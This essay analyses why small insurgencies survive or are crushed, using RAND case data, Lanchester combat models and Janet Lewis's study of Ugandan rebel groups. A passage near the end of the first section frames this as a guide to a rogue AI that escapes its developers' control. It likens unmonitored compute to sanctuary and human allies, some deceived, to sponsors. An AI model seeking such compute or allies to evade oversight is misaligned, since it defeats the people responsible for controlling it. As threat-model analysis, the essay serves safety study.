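# Why small insurgencies grow or are suppressed, and what this suggests about a rogue AI

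## What insurgents need, and what counts as winning

An insurgency is an organised armed campaign by a non-state group to overthrow a government, break away from it or force major political change. Mao Tse-tung's communists fought one in China, and the National Liberation Front (FLN) fought one against French rule in Algeria. Insurgents usually begin with fewer fighters, worse weapons and less money than the state they oppose. In an extreme case, Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters in Cuba in the summer of 1958, while the army hunting them had 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers. The government had fallen by the end of the year. The troop figures come from *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a comparison of 89 insurgencies by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki for RAND, an American research organisation.

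Insurgency overlaps with other kinds of political violence, so where researchers draw the line determines which conflicts they count. In a coup, officers or officials use forces they already command to seize the capital, often within days, whereas insurgents have to build a force first. In a conventional civil war, two armies hold ground and confront each other directly. Biafra's attempt to secede from Nigeria in 1967 looked much more like a conventional war than a guerrilla campaign, but RAND still counted it as an insurgency, reasoning that the rebels could have pursued the same aim by irregular means.

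Terrorism is harder to separate from insurgency. RAND treats it as a tactic that insurgents may or may not use, and concedes that its line between an insurgent organisation and a terrorist one is subjective. Its data include the Provisional Irish Republican Army as an insurgency but exclude a later splinter, the Real Irish Republican Army, as a terrorist group. In practice, the distinction seems to depend on local support. A few holdouts can lie low and rebuild a rebellion if the local population protects them, but without that protection they are an isolated cell.

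Every insurgency begins as an incipient rebel group, which RAND calls a "protoinsurgency". The group has organised to fight but cannot yet hold a base or threaten the government's authority. It typically has little or no military structure and can carry out only limited attacks. Whether it grows depends a good deal on what it can get from the terrain it hides in, foreign backers, and the people around it.

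### Sanctuary

A sanctuary is a place where insurgents can rest, train and organise out of the government's reach. Without one, a weak force has to keep moving, which makes it hard to treat the wounded, drill recruits or store ammunition. A sanctuary also lets insurgents choose when to fight, because they can raid, withdraw where the stronger army cannot follow, and come back when they are ready.

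Revolutionary theorists have disagreed about how much insurgents need secure bases. Mao held that guerrillas could fight without a rear area but could not last long without developing bases. Ernesto "Che" Guevara, who had fought beside Castro, also wanted some inaccessible positions, but he put more trust in a band that was always on the march, and he warned against relying on a foreign host. His ideas led to the theory of the *foco*, in which a small, committed band sets off a rural uprising by its example, without Mao's years of preparation. The Brazilian Carlos Marighella went further and described urban guerrillas with no rear areas and almost no fixed bases. The record favours Mao. According to RAND, none of the foco-style movements in Latin America in the 1960s and early 1970s succeeded, Guevara himself died trying to start one in Bolivia, and the lack of sanctuary crippled nearly every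 urban insurgency. However, a fixed camp also gives the stronger army something to attack.

Researchers sort sanctuary by who controls the ground and whether they consent:

- Voluntary sanctuary lies in another country whose government permits it. The FLN had this in Morocco, Tunisia and Libya.
- Involuntary sanctuary lies in another country whose government cannot prevent it, often because its own army is too weak to keep the insurgents out.
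- Internal sanctuary lies inside the contested country, in terrain or neighbourhoods that the government cannot enter. For several months in 2004 the Iraqi city of Fallujah served al-Qaeda in Iraq and other insurgent groups in this way.

Real cases are less clear-cut than these labels. RAND classed both hosts who armed insurgents and hosts who merely tolerated them as "voluntary". After 2003, Syria at various times supported, allowed, overlooked and obstructed foreign fighters crossing its territory into Iraq, and different parts of its government may have been doing different things at once.

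### Sponsors

A sponsor is an outside state or other body that gives insurgents money, arms, training, territory or troops. In the summary of its 89-case study, RAND separates direct support (air strikes, deployed troops, trainers) from indirect support (financing and equipment). Its example of a sponsor is the United States, which backed the Afghan mujahideen against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Diasporas can also be sponsors. Tamils living abroad paid for much of the war in Sri Lanka, and the Irish diaspora helped fund the Irish Republican Army.

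A sponsor can give a weak force more than it could buy, steal or make locally. A foreign government can send anti-aircraft missiles, for example, which a poor farming district cannot produce. A sponsor that shares a border can also provide sanctuary, so insurgents often gain supplies and sanctuary together and can lose both at once. They also come to depend on the sponsor, which has its own reasons for helping and may stop when those reasons change.

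### The population

The people around the insurgents supply most of the other things they need: recruits, food, places to sleep, and information about where the army is and who has been talking to it. RAND observes that casualties heavy enough to break a regular army often don't exhaust an insurgency's supply of recruits, so a government can win most of the fights and still face as many enemies as before. Civilians can also do much of the routine work. Mao wanted everyone between sixteen and forty-five in local militia units that would stand guard, collect information, arrest traitors and provide men for the regular forces.

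Insurgents also need local people to keep quiet about them. A small force survives largely because the larger one cannot find it, and neighbours usually know things that the army does not. A household that doesn't report a stranger helps the insurgents, whether or not it likes him.

Popular support is the population's sympathy for the insurgents. Tangible support is the recruits, money, weapons, supplies, intelligence and shelter that the insurgents actually receive, from whatever source. Sympathy doesn't always turn into help, and help can come without sympathy. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka, had many committed supporters, but according to reports that RAND cites, they also forced children into their ranks and seized money from citizens. Conscripts and seized money count as tangible support but aren't evidence of popular support, and RAND found the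 group's actual popularity hard to judge.

A separate RAND study, *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010), reports that popular and tangible support usually went together, but in the conflicts where they diverged, victory followed tangible support. This goes against the old doctrine that popular support is the key to success. Charles Wolf's *Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* was already proposing an alternative to that doctrine in 1965. The RAND finding deserves some caution because the study defines tangible support as the insurgents' ability to replenish people, equipment, money, intelligence and sanctuary. A group that can no longer replace its losses is already most of the way to defeat, so the measure is rather close to the outcome it is supposed to predict.

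The distinction also changes what a government should try to do. In *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context*, the RAND social scientist Christopher Paul says past efforts to reduce tangible support combined persuading local people to give less with using border control or diplomacy to stop help from abroad. Of these methods, border control does not depend on changing anyone's mind.

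### Who won?

Datasets on insurgency commonly need some rule for turning a long and messy war into one word. RAND used four categories.

In a government win, the government destroys the insurgents' fighters, their political organisation or both, or ends the rebellion through politics while conceding little. In an insurgent win, the rebels overthrow the government, break away with their territory or force a political upheaval through existing institutions. In a mixed outcome, neither side gets all it wanted, typically because the government survives but makes real concessions. The fourth category, ongoing, covers wars that are still being fought and those that have faded without a clear result.

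Many cases are hard to score as a win or a loss. Britain had effectively suppressed the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya before the state of emergency ended in 1959, but Kenya was independent by 1963. France had beaten the FLN in Algeria on most military measures by the end of the 1950s, but Algeria was independent by 1962. RAND scored Kenya as a government victory and Algeria as a defeat. Both scores are defensible, but a reader who cares only about who governed afterwards would score the two cases the same way. Outcomes are also hard to date. Governments tend to lose suddenly, as officers and officials rush to change sides, while beaten insurgencies fade over years and sometimes return. Peru defeated the Shining Path, a Maoist movement, in 1992 and was fighting it again about a decade later.

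RAND's 89 cases divide into 28 government wins, 26 insurgent wins, 19 mixed outcomes and 16 ongoing wars. The insurgents' win rate therefore depends on whether the total includes mixed outcomes and ongoing wars.

| Cases in the denominator | Number | Insurgents won | Government won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided (a clear win for one side) | 54 | 48% | 52% |
| Ended (decided plus mixed) | 73 | 36% | 38% |
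| All (ended plus ongoing) | 89 | 29% | 31% |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the insurgents' share of clear victories, and the second is the share of finished wars that they won outright. The third is the weakest guide to anyone's prospects, because it counts every unfinished war as one the insurgents failed to win. By choosing which row to cite, someone can make rebellion look promising (insurgents win about half the time) or hopeless (they win fewer than three times in ten).

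The insurgents' win rate depends mostly on how mixed outcomes are counted. *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) has no mixed category and sorts 71 insurgencies into insurgent wins and counterinsurgent wins. Sorting the 19 mixed cases in RAND's 2006 data the same way could put the insurgents' share of ended wars anywhere from 36%, if every mixed case went to the government, to 62%, if every one went to the rebels. Updating the data for later events matters much less. Sri Lanka and Afghanistan were both coded as ongoing in 2006. The Sri Lankan army has since defeated the Tamil Tigers and the Taliban have retaken Kabul, but adding those two results leaves the insurgents' share of decided wars at 48%.

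### Two ways to misread the numbers

Most research on insurgency compares how often groups with some advantage won with how often groups without it did. This can show that an advantage and victory go together, but not that one caused the other. If insurgents with foreign sponsors win more often, the sponsors' weapons may have made the difference. But foreign governments may also prefer to back groups that already look like winners, or something else, such as a hated and incompetent government, may have brought both the sponsors and the victory. RAND makes this point about its own results, and adds that with samples of this size, outcomes must differ by roughly 20 per cent before one can be confident that the difference is more than chance.

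RAND's count of insurgent wins suffers from selection bias, meaning that the cases it studied differ systematically from those it left out. RAND drew most of its 89 cases from an earlier list that required at least 1,000 deaths, and groups that collapse early rarely kill that many people. RAND can therefore say that most insurgencies fail and yet count 26 insurgent wins against 28 government ones, because most of the failures are missing from its cases. It cites one estimate that every Latin American insurrection on the Cuban model failed, so completely that not even the names survived. It also warns that its finding about wars of independence, which the rebels nearly always won, leaves out every group that wanted independence but never gained enough momentum to be counted. If there were nine forgotten failures for each of the 89 recorded cases (a number invented for illustration), the insurgents'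 win rate would fall from 29% to about 3%.

Missing failures can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that sanctuary mainly helps a group survive its first year. Groups that survived without it must have had some other advantage, such as an unusually good leader or an incompetent opponent. If we study only survivors, we compare ordinary groups that had sanctuary with exceptional groups that did not, and sanctuary looks less valuable than it was. But if many groups had sanctuary and still died early, leaving them out makes it look more valuable than it was. We can't tell from the survivors alone which error is larger. Choosing cases by date can cause a similar problem. The first 30 of the 71 insurgencies that Paul and colleagues studied were limited to those that began and ended between 1978 and 2008, which excludes any rebellion still under way at the end of that period.

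### The comparison with AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and operators and against their intentions. It consists mainly of its model weights, the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds to inputs. The weights are a file that does nothing until it runs on compute, the specialised processors that AI systems need, and most of these sit in data centres whose owners can switch them off. A rogue AI with a copy of its own weights would therefore need unmonitored compute, meaning processors that can run it and whose use is not observed by anyone willing and able to stop it. It would probably also need human allies to rent machines, move money or do physical work, whether they help knowingly, for pay or because it has deceived them. Unmonitored compute is something like an insurgency's sanctuary, and human allies are something like its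 sponsors, recruits and quiet neighbours. The question is whether the conditions that separate rebellions that grow from those that governments suppress early would also decide what happens to a rogue AI, or whether software that can copy itself is so different from a band of guerrillas that the history of insurgencies is a poor guide.

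## Mathematical models of a small hidden force against a large visible one

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to military and business decisions, have tried since the 1960s to calculate how much a small force gains by being hard to find. Most of their equations are based on two that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 with air combat in mind. Lanchester's equations describe how two forces wear each other down, and solving them shows which runs out first.

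### Aimed fire and blind fire

Suppose that *R* regulars fight *G* guerrillas in the open. Each guerrilla puts regulars out of action at a steady rate *a*, and each regular puts guerrillas out of action at a steady rate *c*:

dR/dt = −aG and dG/dt = −cR

Here dR/dt is the change in *R* per unit of time. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant throughout the battle, cR² − aG². The regulars win if it is positive, and the guerrillas win if it is negative. The model is called the "square law" because the size of each force is squared. Kress (2020) reviews the field in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* and draws the traditional military lesson that a side should concentrate its forces, because doubling its kill rate doubles its strength, but doubling its numbers quadruples it.

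Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, adapted the equations to an ambush. The guerrillas can see the regulars and aim at them, so the first equation stands. The regulars can only fire into the area where the guerrillas might be, and they hit fewer when there are fewer to hit:

dR/dt = −aG and dG/dt = −bRG

Dividing again gives dR/dG = a/(bR), or bR dR = a dG. Integrating both sides shows that (b/2)R² − aG stays constant. The guerrillas win if it starts out negative, which means that

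G > bR²/(2a)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.00002, guerrillas facing 1,000 regulars need more than 0.00002 × 1,000² / 0.2 = 100 fighters to win. If the regulars can aim as well as the guerrillas (*c* = 0.1), the square law applies and the guerrillas need more than 1,000, so concealment lowers the threshold by 900. The size of the regular force still matters, because *R* is squared. Hidden guerrillas need more than 400 fighters against 2,000 regulars, and more than 10,000 against 10,000.

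Both versions assume that the sides fight until one has nobody left, but armies rarely do. Castro's guerrillas did not have to kill every soldier in Cuba's army, because it stopped fighting for the government. *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2019) adds each side's tolerance for losses to the equations.

### How much is hiding worth?

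The tenfold saving in the example comes from the choice of *b*. *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies* (Kress, 2014) takes the chance of hitting a guerrilla to be the guerrillas' share of the surrounding population, whose size is *P*, so *b* is the regulars' kill rate divided by *P*. If the kill rate is again 0.1, the 100 guerrillas in the example are hiding among 5,000 people. Among 50,000 people, just over ten guerrillas would be enough. But these figures assume that the army fires at people at random.

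In his 2020 review, Kress scales the regulars' fire differently, so that it starts out as effective as aimed fire and gets worse as the guerrillas' numbers fall. Concealment is then worth much less. The guerrillas in the example need about 707 fighters, instead of the 1,000 they would need without concealment, and hiding in a larger crowd doesn't help them. Both versions are called Deitchman's model, so the value of concealment in any such calculation depends mostly on how badly the regulars are assumed to shoot at the start.

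Real armies usually know something about where their enemies are. Kress and Niall MacKay added a number µ for the share of the guerrillas' positions that the army knows. At µ = 0 the army fires blindly, and at µ = 1 it can aim at every guerrilla. The table applies µ to the worked example, with the guerrillas among 5,000 people.

| Share of guerrilla positions known (µ) | Guerrillas needed to beat 1,000 regulars |
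|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1% | about 175 |
| 10% | about 380 |
| 50% | about 740 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

The army benefits most from its first small gains in information. Once it can locate one guerrilla in ten, the guerrillas need nearly four times as many fighters. Kress concludes that a given percentage increase in kill rate helps an army more than the same percentage increase in information. This follows almost directly from how the model is built, since a better kill rate improves every shot and better information improves only some of them. He says the practical choice between the two depends on their relative cost.

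Hiding also affects whether guerrillas should stay together. Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents*, had in mind the 2006 war in Lebanon, where Israeli forces outnumbered the militia Hezbollah by almost ten to one but could not find most of its fighters in the villages. They found that insurgents usually do best to spread out when the regular army's intelligence is poor. In their worked example, beating 100 guerrillas in one place takes just over 1,000 regular soldiers, while beating two groups of 50, each hidden among 5,000 people, takes 707 per group, or 1,414 in all. With perfect intelligence, spreading out no longer helps and the insurgents concentrate in a single stronghold.

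The result depends on the army fixing its deployments in advance. If the survivors of one battle can march to the next, 1,000 regulars are again exactly enough to break even, because defeating the first 50 guerrillas leaves 707 of them. Researchers still study how to divide forces, for example in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026), which cites Deitchman's original article.

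### Recruits and sanctuary

A battle with fixed numbers leaves out the main thing a new insurgency has to do, which is grow. The following equation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. It holds the number of regulars constant, lets the guerrillas recruit at a rate *r* for each existing member, and puts a share *s* of them in sanctuary, where the regulars cannot hit them:

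dG/dt = G(r − b(1−s)R)

With 1,000 regulars and *b* = 0.00002 as before, an exposed guerrilla force loses 2% of its members per unit of time. If *r* is 0.015, the force shrinks by 0.5% per unit of time when it has no sanctuary. With half of it in sanctuary (*s* = 0.5), losses fall to 1% and the force grows by 0.5%, doubling in about 139 units of time. Its size stays constant when a quarter of it is in sanctuary. The government would need 1,500 regulars to stop the growth at *s* = 0.5 and 7,500 at *s* = 0.9.

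Whether the force grows depends on *r*, *b*, *s* and *R*, but not on *G*. The condition for growth is the same for a band of ten as for an army of a thousand, because blind fire removes the same fraction of each. This understates the danger to the band of ten, because deterministic equations leave out chance, and a few arrests can wipe out a tiny group that was growing on average. If each guerrilla independently recruits at a rate of 0.015 and dies at a rate of 0.01, the standard formula for such processes gives a group of *n* a (2/3)ⁿ chance of dying out. That is 67% for a lone founder, about 30% for three people, and under 2% for ten. Random versions of Lanchester's equations exist, but Kress says researchers use them less because they are harder to compute.

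The illustration also overstates how much sanctuary helps guerrillas. It assumes that those in a safe camp recruit as fast as those living among potential recruits, and that the supply of recruits never runs out. Relaxing either assumption would raise the share of the force that must be in sanctuary for the group to grow.

### Why more force may not finish an insurgency

An army that can't tell guerrillas from civilians may create recruits by hitting the wrong people. Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, built this into Deitchman's equations. Intelligence guides a share µ of the regulars' fire to real guerrillas, and the rest lands on the population at random. Some of the random fire hits guerrillas anyway, in proportion to their share of the population, but most of it hits civilians. Each civilian casualty produces θ new recruits. The government also sends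 *m* fresh regulars per unit of time. In the notation used so far:

dR/dt = m − aG

dG/dt = cR × [θ(1−µ)(1 − G/P) − µ − (1−µ)G/P]

The first term in the square brackets counts new recruits, and the other two count guerrillas lost to guided and random fire. The number of regulars multiplies the whole bracket, so more regulars make the insurgency grow or shrink faster but can't turn growth into decline.

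Intelligence can. When the guerrillas are few, G/P is close to zero, and the bracket is positive whenever µ is below θ/(1+θ). Below that level of intelligence a small insurgency grows however large the army is, until it reaches

G = P × [1 − 1/((1−µ)(1+θ))]

Suppose one person joins for every ten civilians hit (θ = 0.1) and intelligence guides one shot in twenty (µ = 0.05). Both numbers are invented. The army would need µ above 9.1% to shrink a small insurgency, so the insurgency settles at 4.3% of the population, or about 4,300 people in a district of 100,000. At that size the guerrillas inflict losses of *aG* per unit of time. The government can contain the insurgency indefinitely if reinforcements exceed those losses, but otherwise it eventually loses. With µ above 9.1% the army can eradicate the insurgency, unless the guerrillas start out numerous enough to destroy the army first.

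So far µ is fixed. Kress and Szechtman also let intelligence improve as either force grows and worsen as the guerrillas dwindle, since there are fewer of them to observe. An army may then reduce the insurgents to a few while its information is good, lose track of those who remain, and hit more civilians while looking for them, which brings in new recruits and lets the insurgency recover. In this version the army can contain the insurgency but never eradicate it. Kress adds that the conflict may have two equilibria. The one with little government violence is fragile, and a small shift in the balance of forces can bring the government down. The one with heavy violence is more stable.

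If recruitment has a ceiling, the claim that an army can never eradicate the guerrillas is too strong. The army's random fire removes more guerrillas as the army grows, so a large enough army could contain them at a level below one person, which in practice is eradication. Kress does say that recruitment falls as a finite population runs down, and he makes an exception for a state that completely ignores civilian casualties when summarizing the result.

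The assumption that violence produces recruits is just as important. *Governments, Civilians, and the Evolution of Insurgency* (Bennett 2008) simulates individual civilians, soldiers and insurgents early in a rebellion. In this simulation, a government counterattack can also frighten nearby civilians out of joining. If fear outweighs anger, θ is negative and indiscriminate force works, however brutal it is.

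Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, replaced the fixed number of recruits per casualty with curves. In one, light damage produces almost no recruits, heavier damage produces many, and then the effect levels off. In another, recruitment rises and then falls, because extreme violence cuts the insurgents off from the people or turns communities against them. They give the brutal campaigns in Guatemala and El Salvador as examples of the second. With curves like these, the same war can have several stable outcomes, and under some conditions a government that increases its firepower loses a war it would otherwise have won. They warn that the link from civilian casualties to recruits needs evidence, and cite a study that questions it in the case of American drone strikes in Pakistan.

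### Territory and loyalty

The models so far concern fighters hidden in a crowd, but *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) models rebels who already hold some territory. Part of the population supports the rebels, the rest supports the government, and each side controls some of its own supporters and some of the other side's. Troops in hostile areas are busy policing them, so only forces in friendly areas attack.

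The outcome depends on how fast a side frees areas inhabited by its own supporters, divided by how fast the enemy captures such areas. This ratio can be called the side's home advantage. Let *q* be the share of the population that supports the rebels.

- The government wins if the rebels' home advantage is below (1−q)/q.
- The rebels win if the government's home advantage is below q/(1−q).
- Otherwise the war ends in a stalemate.

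Rebels with 10% support need a home advantage of at least 9 to survive, while those with 40% support need at least 1.5. Holding their own areas more firmly can save them from defeat, but to win they have to fight effectively where people oppose them.

These conditions don't depend on the starting sizes of the two forces, which largely decide the battle in Lanchester's original equations. This is because a side's attacking strength here is the friendly population it controls, so a foothold grows in proportion to its size, like money earning interest. Whether rebels start with one village or ten, their success depends on freeing friendly villages faster than the government retakes them. If they do, the eventual outcome is the same from either starting point.

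This result depends on people's loyalties never changing. Atkinson and colleagues also tried a version in which people drift towards whichever side controls more of the country. In that version, stalemates don't last, one side eventually takes everything, and the starting position matters again. A rebel group that starts with little enough territory and few enough supporters always fails, whatever its home advantage. The two versions give opposite answers for a group that is just starting out, only because loyalties are fixed in the first and shift towards the likely winner in the second.

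The fixed-loyalty model also covers direct and indirect support from sponsors, though unlike RAND it counts training as indirect. Suppose 20% of the population supports the rebels and each side has a home advantage of 2. To save the rebels from defeat, weapons and training must double their effectiveness in friendly areas, and for the rebels to win, their effectiveness in hostile areas must increase more than eightfold. If a sponsor sends its own aircraft, the rebels cannot lose, but they win only if the aircraft hit the government's home territory hard enough. The guarantee against defeat assumes the sponsor takes almost no losses and never withdraws.

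### How well do the models fit real wars?

Most attempts to fit Lanchester's equations to data use conventional battles. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists applications to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the current war in Ukraine. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports errors below 0.5% for German losses at Kursk, compared with 7% for an older version early in the battle. It leaves asymmetric warfare to future research.

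Irregular wars have had less attention than conventional ones. *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries* (2022) cites two comparisons of models with data, one for Vietnam and one for the Syrian civil war. The Vietnam work is by Schaffer (1968), a RAND researcher who extended Deitchman's approach to the small engagements typical of an insurgency's early stages. He thought his equations were useful for checking whether reported casualties were credible, but "not adequate to predict the outcome of an insurgency".

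Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data with which to test their model, but in June 2011 they applied it to three conflicts using rough estimates:

- In Libya they judged that the government would have crushed the revolt without NATO's air strikes, and that with them a long stalemate was most likely unless the intervention turned to regions loyal to the regime. The rebels won within months.
- In Syria they expected the government to lose an armed revolt, because its core support was about 10% of the population. It held out until December 2024.
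- In Afghanistan they expected the stalemate to continue as long as loyalties held, and suggested that the government could prevent a Taliban takeover by keeping the support of the people it already controlled. The Taliban took the country ten years later.

By 2014, Kress described the model's predictions as consistent with events in all three countries, and cited Afghanistan and Syria as empirical confirmation that governments can contain insurgencies but not eradicate them. Both of those governments have since fallen. The equations allow for government defeat, so this doesn't refute them, and a sponsor's withdrawal or a shift in loyalties could explain either case. But nobody has measured home advantage, µ or θ, so a modeler can choose values that fit almost any outcome. Kress named data as the main obstacle, and hoped that social networks would eventually let researchers follow public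 mood during a war.

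## How many rebel groups fail before they are noticed

The standard lists of civil wars leave out conflicts that killed too few people, as does the list behind most of RAND's 89 cases. The Armed Conflict Dataset from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (UCDP/PRIO) requires 25 battle deaths in a calendar year, and the older Correlates of War dataset requires 1,000. News outlets also have to report the deaths, and new rebel groups tend to kill few people, and to do so in places where few reporters go.

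Researchers rely heavily on these lists. Lewis (2020), in *How Insurgency Begins*, reviewed ten political science journals from 2003 to 2019 and found 189 statistical articles on when civil conflicts start, continue or recur. Of these, 147 (78%) used one of four datasets, none of which is designed to capture a conflict's first stages. The lists can also date a war late. The Correlates of War dates the start of the conflict with Uganda's Lord's Resistance Army to 1993, but the group formed in 1988, so researchers who use that date to study what produced the rebellion are examining conditions five years too late.

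### Sixteen groups in Uganda

Janet Lewis, a political scientist, tried to find every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, when the current president, Yoweri Museveni, seized power. Uganda suits this research because its broad amnesty law lets surviving rebels talk openly about what they did. Lewis's early poster *Initiating Insurgency* describes more than 230 interviews with former rebel leaders, military and intelligence officials, local officials, and civilians who had lived where groups formed. She also collected all Ugandan newspaper articles on armed conflict from 1986 to 2002.

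She counted a group as viable if it kept a base inside Uganda for at least three months with at least 100 troops. She set this low threshold to identify groups that posed even a minimal challenge to the government.

Of the 16 groups she found, four became viable: the Lord's Resistance Army, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. The other 12 could not hold a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before the government destroyed them or they fled across a border. The table shows how many groups the standard lists miss.

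| List | Ugandan rebel groups since 1986 | Share that became viable |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | 1 | 100% |
| UCDP/PRIO | 7 | 57% at most |
| Lewis | 16 | 25% |

The 57% figure is correct only if all four viable groups are among UCDP/PRIO's seven. Someone who knew only the Correlates of War list would conclude that every rebel group in Uganda became a serious threat.

None of the 16 groups overthrew the government, including those that became viable. This zero success rate depends on starting the count in 1986, which leaves out the earlier rebellion that Museveni himself led and won.

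Even 16 is probably too few. If a group's members all died and no newspaper mentioned it, Lewis would have had trouble finding it. There is also no sharp line between a rebel group and some friends who talk about rebelling. The earlier in a group's formation we start counting, the more failures we'll find, so the failure rate of new rebel groups depends on when we say a group begins.

### Why some of them survived

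Lewis argues that a new group's survival depends mainly on whether local people tell the government about it. New groups are usually small, poor and secret. The Lord's Resistance Army, which later abducted roughly 25,000 children, began as a small, poorly armed band that tried to win people over, often with songs. Even a weak state can destroy a group like that once it knows who the members are and where to find them.

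Villagers often know about a new rebel group, and it takes only a few of them to give it away. At this stage, the rebels therefore need villagers to keep quiet more than they need the food, money and recruits that most studies mean by civilian support.

New rebel groups can rarely force civilians to keep quiet, because they can't tell who has talked and so can't credibly threaten to punish informers. Instead they try to look worth protecting, by attacking weak government targets and spreading boastful rumours about their easy victories. Villagers can't check how strong the rebels are, so the rumours matter a great deal. Villagers have less reason to report rebels if they think the group is capable and its cause is just. Lewis notes that the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and RENAMO in Mozambique also treated civilians less violently at first. Coercion becomes more likely once a group has its own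 network of informants and enough armed men to carry out its threats.

People mostly believe rumours that come from relatives. Lewis argues that the structure of kinship ties lets a favourable story travel widely in an ethnically homogeneous area, while in a mixed area it reaches fewer people and more of them go to the authorities. *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* (Larson and Lewis, 2014) presents a version of this argument as a game-theoretic model of a rumour network. Some direct evidence comes from a study of two Ugandan villages, in which news travelled eight times more widely in the homogeneous one, according to *Kinship and insurgency*, Merriman's account of a talk Lewis gave in 2020. But two villages can differ in many ways besides ethnicity, so the gap may have other causes.

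Consistent with the theory, Lewis found that of the 16 groups, only those formed in ethnically homogeneous areas became viable. The poster measures diversity with a standard index, the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. The index averaged 0.20 where rebel groups became viable and 0.47 where they failed. The poster gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.03, so if diversity made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 3% of the time. The more common two-tailed test would roughly double that figure and miss the usual 5% cut-off. A sample of only 16 groups is unlikely to give much stronger evidence.

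Lewis found no sign that the more capable rebels chose better places to start. Where groups launched was unrelated to ethnic diversity, poverty, literacy, rough terrain or distance from a border. The four successful groups may still have had better leaders by chance. They also weren't entirely independent cases, since the Lord's Resistance Army took in former fighters of the Holy Spirit Movement.

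Merriman also objects that comparing two groups can't separate the effect of a group's cause from the effect of local kinship networks. Lewis compared pairs of groups to see why one became viable and the other did not, and in one pair, one group was fighting to restore the deposed president Milton Obote. That must have affected how local people saw it, whatever their kinship networks looked like. Lewis gives causes a smaller role. In *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?* (2016), she argues that ethnic mobilisation was unimportant to how Uganda's armed groups first formed. She also found that some groups acquired their grievances after they had started fighting, when the government retaliated. A researcher who arrived once the war was under way could easily mistake these real grievances for the reason it began.

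### A government informer in every village

If silence protects new rebels, a government can stop them by making silence harder to keep. Museveni's government in Uganda built a civilian intelligence network with a security representative in every village. In her 2020 talk, Lewis largely credited this network with the absence of rebel groups in the country. The network helps the state find new groups, and people are less likely to start one if they expect to be found.

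Deterrence makes failure rates harder to interpret. If only the best-prepared rebels still try, the share of groups that become viable could rise even though the state has become much better at stopping them. The state's success then lies in how few groups form, which can't be learned from a list of rebel groups alone.

The network also has drawbacks and limits. According to Merriman, Lewis described Uganda as very repressive, with few civil liberties and few viable opposition parties. Informers in Ugandan villages also can't report on camps in another country. The Allied Democratic Forces survived in eastern Congo, and in June 2023 they crossed back and killed about 40 people at a school in western Uganda. The village network may have prevented new rebellions without eliminating an older one based abroad.

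### How typical is Uganda?

Lewis restricts her argument mainly to the rural areas of weak states. She gives reasons to think that the standard datasets miss early failures well beyond Uganda, and she tried to compile a fuller list of groups formed in eastern and central Africa since 1997. She uses evidence from these neighbouring countries to examine how far the Ugandan findings apply elsewhere. This evidence is useful but weaker than the Ugandan study. Few countries have an amnesty that lets former rebels speak freely, so a regional list is likely to miss more of the smallest groups.

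The 25% viability rate is also imprecise. If we treat the 16 groups as independent draws from a larger population of similar rebellions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 52%. Uganda is good evidence that the standard lists can omit most attempts, but much weaker evidence about what share of attempts fail elsewhere. Fewer groups might form in a country with better police, and fewer of those might last three months, while many more might form and last in a country with no functioning government.

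### How terrorist groups end, and how large they grow

Data on terrorist groups cover many more cases, including small groups that never fought a war. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) lists 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006, of which 404 had ended by 2006 and 244 were still active. Its percentages are usually based on the 268 groups whose members mostly gave up terrorism. They exclude the other 136, which splintered and whose members kept fighting under other names.

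| Main reason the group ended | Groups | Share of the 268 | Share of all 404 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined politics or turned to nonviolence | 114 | 43% | 28% |
| Police or intelligence work | 107 | 40% | 26% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 7% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 5% |
| Splintered or joined other groups | 136 | – | 34% |

Not all of the 43% that ended through politics won a place in government. The category includes El Salvador's FMLN, which negotiated a peace agreement and became a legal party, but also a French group that carried out several attacks in 1990 and 1991 to protest against the Gulf War and then stopped. "Victory" is also a loose term. It covers some groups that wanted an independent Armenia and got it when the Soviet Union collapsed, though they had done nothing to cause the collapse.

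Outcomes varied a lot with a group's peak size. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than 25% of the time, while groups that never reached 1,000 rarely won. Policing was quite effective against groups below 1,000 members but almost never ended larger ones. Nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, which put them in the range where police usually succeeded and groups rarely won.

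Some of these groups were tiny. In 1984 and 1985, police arrested all seven known members of the United Freedom Front, which had claimed about ten bombings around New York. The Black Liberation Army carried out about 20 ambushes of American police officers, but 18 of its members were in prison by 1974, and few attacks followed. Jones and Libicki think police do well against such groups because they are permanently present, know the area and can recruit informers. This is close to Lewis's explanation, although the places are very different.

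Peak size is known only after the fact, and a group on its way to winning attracts members, so the size figures don't give the odds facing a new group. Jones and Libicki make a similar point about survival. In their regression, peak size alone explained 32% of the variance, and adding all their other variables (ideology, income, political freedom and goals) raised this only to 34%. Larger groups tended to last longer, but that may be because groups that last have more time to recruit.

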